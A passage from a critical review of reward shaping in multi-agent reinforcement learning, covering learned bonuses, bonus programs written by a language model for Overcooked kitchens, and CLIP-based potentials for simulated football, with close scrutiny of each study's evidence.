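The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The centrally trained agents covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, while the other two groups covered 0.89 and 0.96. The task reward is never positive, so a score of 1.92 must include some of the hand-written bonuses that the agents also received. The higher score may therefore reflect those bonuses more than success at the task.

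The design of the learned bonus could also explain why it didn't help. In ARMS, the network is trained to rank behaviour as the task reward does. Akella says only that the reward network and the policy train together, and doesn't explain what would make the network's output useful. The experiment shows that this design failed on one small task.

### Bonuses written by a language model

A large language model can write the bonus as a short computer program. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in four Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, the search goes as follows:

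1. The language model reads a description of the task and of the events that the simulator records. It then writes four bonus programs, each of which gives every cook its own bonus.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that crash, give inconsistent results or return numbers outside a fixed range. The language model can try to repair a faulty one.
3. A new pair of cooks trains from scratch with each program, receiving the task reward plus the bonus.
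4. The researchers score each program by the task reward alone.
5. The language model receives the scores and three measurements of how the cooks behaved, and writes four more programs.

Scoring by task reward guards against a program that earns the cooks a high bonus but no soup. The measurements only help the language model revise its programs. One of them, payoff imbalance, compares the total bonuses S₁ and S₂ of the two cooks:

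payoff imbalance = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

In the Forced Coordination runs described earlier, the cook beside the pots earned 7 in bonuses for each soup and its partner earned 1.5. This is an imbalance of 0.65, where 0 means equal sharing. Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two cooks' bonuses from step to step. Action coupling measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's, from 0 if their actions are unrelated to 1 if each action determines the other.

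Action coupling rose in all four kitchens during the search. Payoff imbalance fell sharply in Forced Coordination, where both cooks have to learn their part. But cooks could score well on all three measurements without cooperating usefully. For example, they could pass an onion back and forth for a shared bonus and never serve any soup, which only the task reward would show.

The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 200-step episode.

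| Kitchen | No bonus | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The gain was largest in Coordination Ring, where cooks without a bonus delivered almost nothing usable. They made 11.3 invalid deliveries per episode, and the second-round program reduced this to 0.85. (The baseline task return for this kitchen seems to be wrong. At 20 points each, 0.15 deliveries give 3 points, but the paper reports 13. Its other returns match the deliveries.)

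These are large gains, but the baseline had no bonus, and Urgun and Gungor did not test Overcooked's own hand-written bonuses. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write a useful bonus, but not that its bonus is better than a designer's. Overcooked's code has been public for years, so the language model may have learned from the existing bonuses, and a new task would be a harder test.

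The search tried only eight programs per kitchen. Each program seems to have been trained once, and the published spread measures variation across evaluation episodes, not across training runs. Picking the best of several runs favours lucky ones, and the baseline apparently wasn't picked this way. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 7.65, but it might explain some of the improvement in Cramped Room.

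The scores are also hard to compare with other Overcooked experiments. Cramped Room has one pot, and under the usual rules each soup takes 20 steps to cook, plus at least four to fill and empty the pot. That allows at most eight soups in 200 steps, so an average of 9.40 suggests the rules were different.

Selecting programs by task reward shows only that one pair of cooks did well after a short training run of 21 iterations, not that the bonus preserves the optimal policy. If a program lets cooks collect bonuses repeatedly by looping through the same actions, cooks that train for longer may still find that loop. The limit on each bonus doesn't prevent this, because it applies to single steps and not to the total.

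### A potential based on pictures

A language model can also supply a potential instead of a plain bonus, which restores the guarantee that the optimal policy won't change. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated football in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text.

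The program draws the current state of the game as a picture and compares it with a description of good play, such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". CLIP converts the picture and the text into vectors, and the potential is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the picture matches the text better. The agents receive the usual potential-based bonus multiplied by a constant, and the final state has a potential of zero.

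One description may not suit every stage of training, so a second model, which can process video, uses a replay of the last episode and the training records to pick the next description from a prepared list. Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials covers this switching between descriptions.

Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate and play that looks more sensible to people. But this potential is finely graded, so a step that improves the picture only slightly may earn a negative bonus.

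Ma and colleagues want agents to play in a way that matches human common sense without changing the optimal policy, but these aims can conflict. The potential can make good teamwork easier to discover, but if a trick that defies common sense wins more matches, it still has the higher return after shaping.
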